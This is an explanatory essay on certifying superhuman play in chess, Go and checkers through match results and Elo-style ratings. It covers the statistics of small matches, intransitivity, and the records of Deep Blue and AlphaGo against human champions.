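# Establishing superhuman performance through match results instead of expert judgment

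## Two ways to tell that a player is better than any human

Computer programs play chess, Go, checkers and some other games better than any person does. Researchers call these programs superhuman, and hardly anyone disputes the word. People also apply it to systems that answer questions, write code or translate, but that use is disputed, partly because people mean different things by it and partly because they haven't agreed on how to test it, whereas games have a test that works.

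Most of the evidence comes from chess and Go, two-player games with no dice or hidden cards. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot parry, and many games between strong players end in draws. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the strongest Go player of the preceding decade, in 2016.

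### Judging moves and counting wins

An evaluator can test whether a program plays better than the best human by having an expert judge its moves or by looking at its match results. The expert has to understand a move to judge it, and if the program is the better player, the expert would reject some of its best moves. Match results are decided by the rules, so even a spectator who has never played Go can learn who won, and the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the winning moves worked.

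Experts sometimes misjudge positions. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, checkers masters believed for 97 years that White always won from one position, until the program Chinook refuted this in under a second. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won that game.

The forecasts before the Lee match are a less clear case. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and Go professionals studied the game records. One of them, Myungwan Kim, told SiliconANGLE that the program seemed not to understand *sente*, the initiative a player gains with a move the opponent must answer. According to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game against Lee. AlphaGo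 won four of the five games. Even with a 10 percent chance in each game, a player would win four or more out of five only about once in 2,000 matches.

The professionals may have judged the program's strength in the October games quite well, but it kept training for five months after those games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) put the March version nearly 600 points above the October one, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The professionals' forecast failed because they had studied the earlier version, and only a new match could show how much the program had changed.

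Match results can also convince people who don't understand the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why using Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still be confident of losing. The article compares Deep Blue with a second opponent that picks moves at random, using the probabilities the human would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. The human has the same expectations about each opponent's next move. But an unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for the human because it is probably a strong move the human missed, whereas one from the random player is probably a blunder. An observer who cannot follow a move has to interpret it using what is already known about the player, and the most obvious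 source of that knowledge is the player's record.

### How much better than whom

"Superhuman", as applied to match results, means reliably better than the best human players or practitioners at a stated task under stated conditions. Other writers use the word for much weaker claims, and occasionally for stronger ones.

At the low end, "superhuman" means better than the average person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the word, in quotation marks, for language models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The people behind such averages were often not trying very hard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which programs had overtaken the human score. They found that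 the human baseline for one of its reading tests came from online workers earning \$3.60 an hour, and they contrasted this with chess, where Deep Blue had to face Kasparov.

A stricter usage ranks a system among skilled people. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, sets thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) prints a version of the framework's table that puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the 99th-percentile class, despite their victories over champions, and counts the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman. The lower class is reasonable for Deep Blue, because it beat Kasparov by only one point over six games, which is weak evidence that it could outperform all humans.

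Percentiles are less reliable near the top of the human range. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose placing AI systems on the distribution of scores from a broad sample of educated adults. They concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum depends on one person, and a larger sample might contain someone better. Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because generations of tournaments had already identified top players such as Kasparov and Lee before their matches against machines.

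Perfect play is a level above the best human. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts the whole range of performance on one scale, mostly with examples from computer games.

| Grade | Meaning | Example given by Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing the human cannot | Chess programs against a master, 1966 |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs against a master, 1986 |
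| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess, 1991 |
| High-human | Matches exceptionally good humans | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess, 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess, around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go, beginning in 2017 |
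| Optimal | No better play is possible | Checkers, 2007 |

The grades do not always come in this order. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal without being superhuman. A program can also be far stronger than any human overall and still have odd weaknesses, missing moves that a master sees. For chess, "reliably better" is a more suitable standard than "always wins", which is a little too strict because the weaker side can often hold a draw.

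A match against champions can show that a program is better than the best human, but not that it is perfect or how much stronger a program could be. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee later lost 100 games out of 100 to AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely from self-play, meaning games against itself. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 games out of 60 against top professionals online, then lost 89 out of 100 to a larger AlphaGo Zero.

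Showing that a program plays perfectly requires a proof. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) gave one for checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. They computed the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached a position with a known outcome. This gave them an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. They report that the program Chinook had been much stronger than every human player since 1996, so it was superhuman about eleven years before its play could be called perfect.

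Each of these grades applies to a single task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman across virtually all domains of human interest, and it explicitly excludes AlphaGo.

### What a match certificate needs

A match result certifies that a program is superhuman at a game if four things are in place:

1. a win condition that both sides have agreed on;
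2. strong opponents whose standing is known;
3. playing conditions that both sides accept;
4. enough games to rule out luck.

A win condition is a rule, fixed before play, that determines the winner without anyone assessing the quality of the play. Checkmate is one. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and the players then count the board. White receives compensation, called *komi*, for moving second. DeepMind's matches used a komi of 7.5 points, and the half point makes a tie impossible. As Silver and colleagues point out, the ordinary human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. People usually fill this gap with common sense, but for training the researchers used a stricter set of rules that gives a score for any final position. They scored all their evaluation games under Chinese rules.

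Matches against opponents of known strength show how a program compares with human players. Chris Maddison, a contributor to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that developers can count a program's wins against other programs, but that "it's hard to know whether those metrics are even accurate" until it plays a human. The Fan Hui games gave his team one such comparison. Internal tests made the team confident about the match against Lee, but they still regarded it as the real test.

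Acceptable match conditions are harder to define. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between human and machine can be uneven: what each side perceives, how it acts, its experience of the game, its recorded knowledge, its computing power, its exposure to fear and fatigue, and its common sense. Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared openings with him in mind. Differences in perception and action matter little in a board game, since a person can place the program's stones for it, but the other differences remain. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

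They are probably right about that, but they are arguing against the inference from winning a game to having human-level intelligence. A certificate makes a narrower claim, which holds only for conditions that the human side accepted beforehand as a proper game of Go or chess. In Seoul each player had two hours, then three extra periods of 60 seconds. Lee lost under those terms, and the result holds for Go at that pace regardless of how much electricity the machine used.

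Arithmetic partly determines how many games are enough. If two players are exactly equal, draws are impossible and the games are independent, a given player will win at least four games out of five with probability 6/32, or about 19 percent. AlphaGo's score against Lee alone is therefore weak evidence. An equal player would win sixty games in a row only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. DeepMind used the same reasoning in training AlphaGo Zero, where a new version replaced the old one only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 games. An equal player would pass this test by luck about 2 percent of the time.

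Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games of checkers between 1950 and 1991, narrowly beat the program Chinook in 1992. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the unfinished match left open which was the better player.

### When the two yardsticks disagree

The AlphaGo Zero experiments directly compare agreeing with experts and winning. Silver and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned from records of human games to predict the move a person would play. The other started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The researchers then showed both networks positions from professional games and counted how often each network's top choice matched the professional's move.

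The human-trained network chose the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions, and the self-taught network did so in 49.0 percent. Yet when each network guided a search through possible continuations, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A larger self-taught network, which later beat AlphaGo Master, reached 51.3 percent, so ranking the three by agreement with professionals would have put the weakest player first.

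A score that measures agreement with professionals' moves counts every departure as a miss, even when the player's move is better or is an equally good choice in a different style. A player with a perfect score would copy the professionals exactly, and so would play only as well as they do. The score is informative for weak players, because their departures are mostly mistakes, but it stops being a useful guide at about the level where a player might be superhuman.

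The same networks were also tested on predicting who would win professional games, where the win condition determines the right answer. According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network made the better predictions, but in the table of errors the self-taught network has the lower figure, 0.177 against 0.207. If the table is right, the self-taught network predicted the winners more accurately even though it agreed less with the professionals' moves.

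Chess has a similar split between playing well and predicting human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of ordinary online players. The best of them matched up to 52.9 percent of human moves. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reached at most 46.0 percent, and Stockfish 41.1 percent, although both play far better than the people whose moves they were predicting. Letting Maia search ahead, which gives strong programs much of their strength, made its predictions worse. The players were amateurs, so the result is better evidence about imitation in general than about the judgment of masters.

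Counting matched moves is a crude substitute for expert judgment because it records only what an expert would have played, whereas a real judge sees the program's move and can change his mind. Fan Hui called AlphaGo's 37th move strange but beautiful. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested how far experts can learn from a program's play. They extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internal workings that were absent from human games, turned them into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four got better at finding its moves in similar puzzles. Experts can evidently come to understand, at least in part, play that is better than their own. But the study scored their answers against AlphaZero's own moves, which the grandmasters had good reason to trust because AlphaZero had already played 100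 games against Stockfish without losing.

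## How ratings turn wins and losses into a measure of strength

A match compares only the two players in it, so chess and Go organisations use ratings to compare players who have never met. The most common kind is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It is a number computed from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Computing a rating, like scoring a match, does not require anyone to judge the moves.

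### Expected scores and updates

If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score in one game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 400 only sets the size of a rating point. With that choice, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

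When draws are possible, the formula doesn't show how much of an expected score comes from wins and how much from draws. An expected score of 76 percent over 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

After each game, the rating moves towards the result:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's actual score (1, ½ or 0), and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 and 32 as the values of K that reproduce Elo's own updates.

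Suppose a player rated 1,800 beats one rated 2,000, and K is 20. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and rises to 1,815.2, while the loser drops to 1,984.8. A draw would have raised the weaker player's rating by 5.2 points, and a loss would have lowered it by 4.8. If this player scores 24 percent against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel in the long run, because 24 × 15.2 equals 76 × 4.8. If the player scores more than that, the rating keeps rising until the predicted scores match the results.

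The order of the games slightly affects the final rating because recent games count more. If the same player beats one opponent with a fixed rating of 2,000 and loses to another, the player's final rating is 1,810.1 when the win comes first and 1,810.5 when the loss does. Giving recent games more weight suits people, whose strength changes, but not a finished program, whose strength stays the same. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), which rates AI agents on bargaining games, notes that its ratings depend slightly on run order. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), which tests agents partly through chess, deals with the problem by shuffling its 300 games into 1,000 random orders and averaging the final ratings.

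### Fitting all the results at once

For players whose strength is fixed, it is cleaner to ignore the order and look for the ratings that best explain all the results together. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a single positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Writing $\gamma_i = 10^{R_i/400}$ turns this into the Elo formula. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times i beat j, the probability of the whole set of results, called the likelihood, is

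$$L = \prod_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} \right)^{w_{ij}}$$

The maximum-likelihood ratings are the ones that maximize L. With these ratings, each player's expected total score over the games played equals their actual total.

A player who has only won has no finite best-fitting rating, because raising the rating always makes the results a little more probable. To match ten wins from ten games, the expected total would have to be exactly ten, but the formula always gives less than one point per game, however large the rating lead. This matters because superhuman programs tend to have records like that.

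BayesElo, a free program by the computer scientist Rémi Coulom, solves the problem with a prior, an assumption made before any games are played about which ratings are plausible. This prior favours ratings that are close together, so BayesElo reports a big gap only after many games. In an example from Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating*, BayesElo puts the winner 82 points ahead of the loser after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. An older program, Elostat, reports 600 points in both cases. BayesElo also allows for the advantage of the white pieces in chess, which Coulom estimates at 33 points.

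Some evaluators get a similar effect by adding imaginary games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which rates programs written by AI agents against a fixed pool of competitors, adds one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating. A program that beats ten opponents rated 1,500 then gets a rating of about 2,029, and one that beats a hundred such opponents gets about 2,421. An unbeaten player's rating therefore depends heavily on the number of games it has played and the evaluator's choice of prior.

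Fitting all the games at once also lets a player's later results change the ratings of past opponents. In *Whole-History Rating*, Coulom describes two newcomers who play many games, but only against each other. If one of them then does well against established players, the other's rating ought to rise too, but game-by-game updates leave it unchanged. On 2.3 million test games from an online Go server, the basic Elo update picked the winner 55.1 percent of the time, BayesElo 55.7 percent, and a version that fits the whole history but lets strengths change over time 55.8 percent. Both improvements are small, though larger than chance would explain, and all the figures are low partly because the server arranges even games.

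### A slip in the AlphaGo papers

DeepMind used BayesElo for AlphaGo's ratings, and readers who check its figures are likely to run into a discrepancy. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that beat Fan Hui. Their paper and the later one on AlphaGo Zero both print the formula as

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(c\,(e(b) - e(a))\big)}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{400}$$

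where e(a) and e(b) are the two ratings. This uses the natural exponential, with base 2.718, where Elo's formula has base 10. For a 200-point gap it gives 62 percent, whereas the caption in the AlphaGo Zero paper says 75 percent and the base-10 formula gives 76.

The results fit base 10 much better than the printed formula. In the first paper, the multi-machine version of AlphaGo is rated 3,140 and the single-machine version 2,890. The base-10 formula predicts that the stronger version scores 81 percent, and the printed formula predicts 65 percent. It scored 77 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 70 to 82. In the second paper, Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858, so the predicted score for Zero is 87 percent in base 10 and 69 percent with the printed formula. Zero won their match by 89 games to 11, although that match was played at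 a slower pace than the games used to calculate the ratings.

Coulom's page gives BayesElo's formula in base 10, so the printed version is almost certainly a notation error that did not affect the ratings. With a natural exponential, the constant should be ln(10)/400, or about 1/174.

### How many games a rating needs

Suppose two players are nearly equal and never draw. The score in a single game then has a standard deviation of half a point, so the average over n games has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near equality, one rating point changes the expected score by about 0.00144. Dividing the first number by the second gives the standard error of the measured rating gap:

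$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

A 95 percent interval is therefore about ±68 points after 100 games and ±21.5 after 1,000. Draws narrow the interval because they make the scores less variable. If half the games are drawn, the interval after 100 games is about ±48 points. However, the calculation assumes that the opponent's rating is known exactly, which is rarely true.

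AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol corresponds to a 241-point Elo lead, but because they played only five games, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 90 points behind Lee to 570 ahead.

Lopsided results are a poor way to measure large gaps. In a 100-game match between near equals, one extra win moves the estimated gap by about 7 points. At the far end of the scale, a single game matters far more:

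| Wins out of 100 | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 7 |
| 97 | 604 |
| 98 | 676 |
| 99 | 798 |
| 100 | no finite value |

In DeepMind's tournament, the single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. If all those games had been against one opponent, its estimated lead would be 1,077 points, and a second loss would have reduced that to 957. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee is compatible with any lead above roughly 600 points. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for longer, has a published rating 1,446 points above that version's. That gap implies about one loss in 4,000 games, and a 100-game match is too short to test such a low rate.

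Large gaps on a rating list come mostly from adding up smaller ones. If A is rated 300 points above B, and B 300 points above C, then A will be rated 600 points above C even if A and C have hardly played each other. Whether that 600-point gap is accurate depends on whether the rating model's assumptions hold.

### Relative to whom

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is a convention, and adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A club of beginners could set its average rating at 2,500, and the ratings would predict games within the club just as well. Ratings from two groups that have never played each other, even indirectly, are not comparable. A program's rating can be compared with human ratings only if games connect the program to human players, which is why DeepMind had to anchor AlphaGo's scale to human ratings.

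*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* awards a gold medal to a program that tops a game's rating list, but warns that this doesn't establish a head-to-head win against the leading human. A program can reach the top by beating everyone else more heavily than the leading human does.

### Rock, paper, scissors

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number can describe a player's strength and that this number stays constant during the games. It also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The model even fixes how often A beats C. If A scores 76 percent against B, and B scores 76 percent against C, then A must score 91 percent against C. A score of 80 percent would still be transitive, but it wouldn't fit the model. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly only if, for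 every three players A, B and C, the rating gaps implied by the A-B and B-C results add up to the gap implied by the A-C results.

Consider three players, one who always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings predict an even contest in every pairing, although the same player wins every game in that pairing.

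If a second scissors player joins, rock has two opponents it always beats, and paper has two it always loses to. If the two scissors players split their points when they meet, the best-fitting ratings now put rock 92 points above them and paper 92 points below them, even though nobody's play has changed. The formula therefore predicts that rock will score 74 percent against paper, which actually beats rock every time. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a developer could inflate a program's rating this way by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

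The schedule can distort ratings in the same way without any copies. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that a fixed schedule always has a single set of ratings at which the expected changes are zero, but that if the gaps don't add up, some other schedule leads to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 percent of the time. If A and C never play, A ends up 191 points above B and 382 above C, so the ratings predict that A scores 90 percent against C, when the true figure is 25. Leaving out a different pair changes which player is rated highest.

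Ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) analyses a family of three-player games in which the first player beats the other two and the second beats the third. Say the first player wins 55 percent of games against each opponent, while the second wins 95 percent against the third. Over one game against each opponent, the first player averages 1.10 points and the second 1.40. Since fitted ratings have to match those totals, the second player gets the higher rating despite losing to the first more often than not. This could matter for claims about superhuman programs, because a program that wins nearly every game against weak opponents might get a higher rating than a champion who usually beats it.

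### How often the assumptions fail

Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined an apparent cycle among Go programs in DeepMind's 2015 tournament, which some of them had reported earlier. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its network for judging positions won 70 percent of its games against a version that relied on its network for choosing moves. The move-choosing version won every game against Zen, a commercial program, and Zen won 60 percent of its games against the position-judging version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The researchers' system, multidimensional Elo, predicted all three winners correctly. It gives each player extra numbers to record which kinds of opponent that player does well against.

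The cycle may not be real, though. In Silver and colleagues' table, the position-judging version scored 40 percent against Zen, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 77 percent. That is about what two wins in five games would give, so a few more games could have eliminated the cycle.

There is firmer evidence that cycles exist somewhere in Go. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. The proof constructs players that each begin by filling their own half of the board with stones, in an order that encodes an identity number. Either player can still win or lose after that, because Go allows resignation. Each player then looks up the two numbers in a table and either plays on or resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous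 cycle.

No serious player behaves like that, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that such strategies are weak. They hypothesize that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. The shape is wide where many mediocre strategies can counter one another and narrows towards the best play. To test this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, they mostly used standard search programs to create about 1,000 players per game. The players varied in search depth and random choices, and some tried to lose. The researchers then sorted the players into layers. The first layer contains the players in a mixture that nobody can beat on average, and each later layer is found the same way after removing the earlier ones. The layers were widest at middling strength and shrank towards the strongest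 players.

If this holds for full-sized Go and chess, ratings should be most reliable where people claim superhuman performance. The experiments don't quite establish that, because most of the games were small and most of the players were search programs of similar design. Even in 3-by-3 Go, some cycling remained among the strongest players.

Bertrand and colleagues studied strong human players instead, and gave each player two numbers, a strength and a "consistency", which measures how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. They fitted these numbers to 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model was fully transitive. StarCraft also looked mainly transitive, but less so than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200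 times.

### Whether simple ratings are good enough

The most thorough recent check of the Bradley–Terry model is *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), which used records from chess, Go, Scrabble, tennis, StarCraft, Hearthstone and the board game renju, plus votes on language models. The researchers split each dataset at random and computed ratings from one part. If Bradley–Terry were true, those ratings would add nothing to a model fitted to the other part. The ratings did add something in all eight datasets, so the researchers rejected Bradley–Terry with high confidence.

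That result may reflect deviations too small to matter, since a test with 185,000 chess players and 426,000 Go players can detect very small ones. The test also doesn't identify which assumption failed. Tang and colleagues found that players' skills changed over time, which alone would violate the model. They also note that cycles are hard to test for because most pairs of players have never played each other.

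Different systems were then compared on how well they predict the next game. Each received a penalty that is lower for better predictions and equals 0.693 for a system that always predicts a 50 percent chance of winning.

| Dataset | Elo | TrueSkill | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Go | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
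| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 |

TrueSkill, like Elo, describes a player's strength by one number, but it also tracks how uncertain that number is. In the first four rows, the best of these three systems uses a single strength. Plain Elo did worse than the multidimensional version in Go, but there is little sign in these data that allowing for cycles is worth the extra complication.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. A system with several numbers per player can describe more patterns, but it needs more games to learn them, and most people in these datasets had played only a few dozen to a couple of hundred. In simulations with many games per player, the complex systems did better whenever the data did not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Hearthstone, with 27 contestants averaging more than 4,600 games each, fits that explanation. Tang and colleagues also warn that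 when opponents are chosen arbitrarily, Elo can fail to rank players in a consistent order even if the game is transitive.

Other researchers have tried to do without a single strength scale. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which finds a mixture of players that nobody beats on average and then scores each player against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is one third of each. If a second scissors player joins, the two copies share scissors' third, and the scores don't change. However, a small change in the results can change the mixture sharply. A simpler method, from *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the Elo rating and adds a table of which categories of player counter which. On rock-paper-scissors and the video game Age of Empires II, it was about as accurate as a more elaborate method based on neural networks.

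These methods are most useful for programs, which can easily play one another thousands of times. With that many games, an evaluator can also publish the score for every pairing next to the ratings, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo in 2016, so readers can see where the ratings predict the wrong winner.

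## Matches against human champions

Ratings can compare programs with people only if the two have played each other, and the most important matches in chess and Go consisted of few games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match. AlphaGo's formal matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in 2017, totaled thirteen games. Its only long series was online, around the start of 2017.

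| Contest | Program's score | Opponent's standing | Time for each player | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, May 1997 | 3½–2½ | World champion, rated 2,820 | 2 hours for 40 moves, 1 hour for the next 20, 30 minutes for the rest | 32-node computer with 512 chess chips |
| AlphaGo–Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | European champion, rated 2,908 | 1 hour, then three 30-second periods | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs |
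| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | Winner of 18 world titles | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo online, to January 2017 | 60–0 | Many leading professionals | Fast games | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo–Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | World number one | 3 hours, then five 60-second periods | 4 TPUs |

TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks. The extra periods in Go begin when a player's main time runs out. Each move must then be made within one period, and a player who overruns a period loses that period. The chess and Go ratings come from separate lists, so they are not comparable.

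### What the players agreed beforehand

Kasparov came to New York with his highest rating yet, having beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 the year before. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six.

The match rules, which yergin (2005) copied into a computer-chess forum in *A Blast from the past*, set a normal pace for tournament chess. The Association for Computing Machinery, a scientific society, appointed an arbiter whom both sides had to accept, and its appeals board made the final decision in disputes. An IBM operator moved Deep Blue's pieces and could offer a draw or resign without consulting the machine. Kasparov also agreed that IBM could replace any of the hardware or software during play, as long as it wasn't his turn to move.

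In his 1997 rematch against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. After three draws, he made a well-known opening mistake on the seventh move of the last game and resigned twelve moves later.

Fan Hui chose the time limits and playing conditions for his match against AlphaGo. They played five formal games and five faster informal games with no main time, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. Toby Manning refereed. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

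AlphaGo's 5–0 result in its formal games against Fan Hui is stronger evidence because the games that would count were chosen in advance. A player evenly matched with an opponent wins all five games of a series about 3 percent of the time. With two series to choose from afterwards, the chance of at least one 5–0 result is about 6 percent. The informal results are still evidence of AlphaGo's strength, and Silver and colleagues used all ten games to place it on the human rating scale. They rated it 232 points above Fan Hui, close to the 241 points that an 8–2 score alone implies.

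Both of Fan Hui's wins came in the fast, informal games, but this could easily be luck rather than a sign that AlphaGo played worse when hurried. If AlphaGo was equally likely to lose at either pace, two losses would both fall among the informal games 22 percent of the time.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. He lost the first three games in Seoul, won the fourth and lost the fifth. By the end of 2016 DeepMind had a new version, AlphaGo Master. It ran on 4 TPUs, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

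Master first played online, under the account names Magister and Master, with no referee or formal terms. Morris (2017), in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*, describes the 60 games as unofficial and lists Ke Jie among the players who lost. DeepMind then arranged a formal match with Ke in Wuzhen, China, at a slower pace than the match with Lee. AlphaGo won all three games, the first by only half a point.

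### What so few games can prove

Most of these scores would not be very surprising between equal players.

| Score | Chance that an equal player does at least as well | Estimated Elo lead | Leads compatible with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue 3½–2½ Kasparov | 39% | 58 | 140 behind to 310 ahead |
| AlphaGo 5–0 Fan Hui | 3% | no finite value | 34 ahead or more |
| AlphaGo 4–1 Lee Sedol | 19% | 241 | 160 behind to 920 ahead |
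| AlphaGo 60–0 online | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | no finite value | 516 ahead or more |
| AlphaGo 3–0 Ke Jie | 12.5% | no finite value | 94 behind or more |

The 39 percent figure for chess assumes that equal players draw half their games. The last column gives 95 percent intervals. The interval for Lee's match is wider than the one quoted earlier for the same score (90 behind to 570 ahead) because it uses exact binomial probabilities, the more cautious method for five games. The chess interval is a rough approximation.

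For the unbeaten records, the lower limit is the rating lead that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time. A program that wins each game with probability p wins 60 in a row with probability $p^{60}$. Setting $p^{60} = 0.05$ gives p = 0.951, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 points. The online run therefore supports a win probability above 95 percent, while the Ke Jie match alone would be compatible with AlphaGo being slightly weaker than Ke.

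The 95 percent is an average over everyone AlphaGo played online. Its chance against Ke, who played only a few of the 60 games, could have been lower. The games were also fast, and hurrying probably hurts people more than it hurts a program. A 500-point lead in fast games against a mixed field of professionals doesn't establish the same lead over the best player when each side has three hours.

### Why the Go world accepted the result

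Two decades of professional games had already established Lee's strength, so the only unknown in his five-game match was AlphaGo's. A match of that length between two unknown players would have revealed little about either. Ke Jie's and Kasparov's strength was also well established before they played their matches against machines.

Lee's match also refuted the professionals' forecast that AlphaGo had at most a 10 percent chance in each game. A 4–1 win for AlphaGo is about 350 times as likely if the players are equal as it is with a 10 percent chance in each game, but only about twice as likely if AlphaGo has a 90 percent chance in each game as it is if they are equal. The match was therefore strong evidence that AlphaGo was not far weaker than Lee, but little evidence about whether it was level with him or far ahead.

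AlphaGo won twelve games and lost one over the three formal matches. A player exactly as strong as each opponent would do at least that well about once in 585 attempts. The combined record doesn't measure any single version of AlphaGo, because the version changed between matches, but each new version beat an opponent at least as strong as the last. The online run would have been convincing on its own under formal match conditions, which the match with Ke provided.

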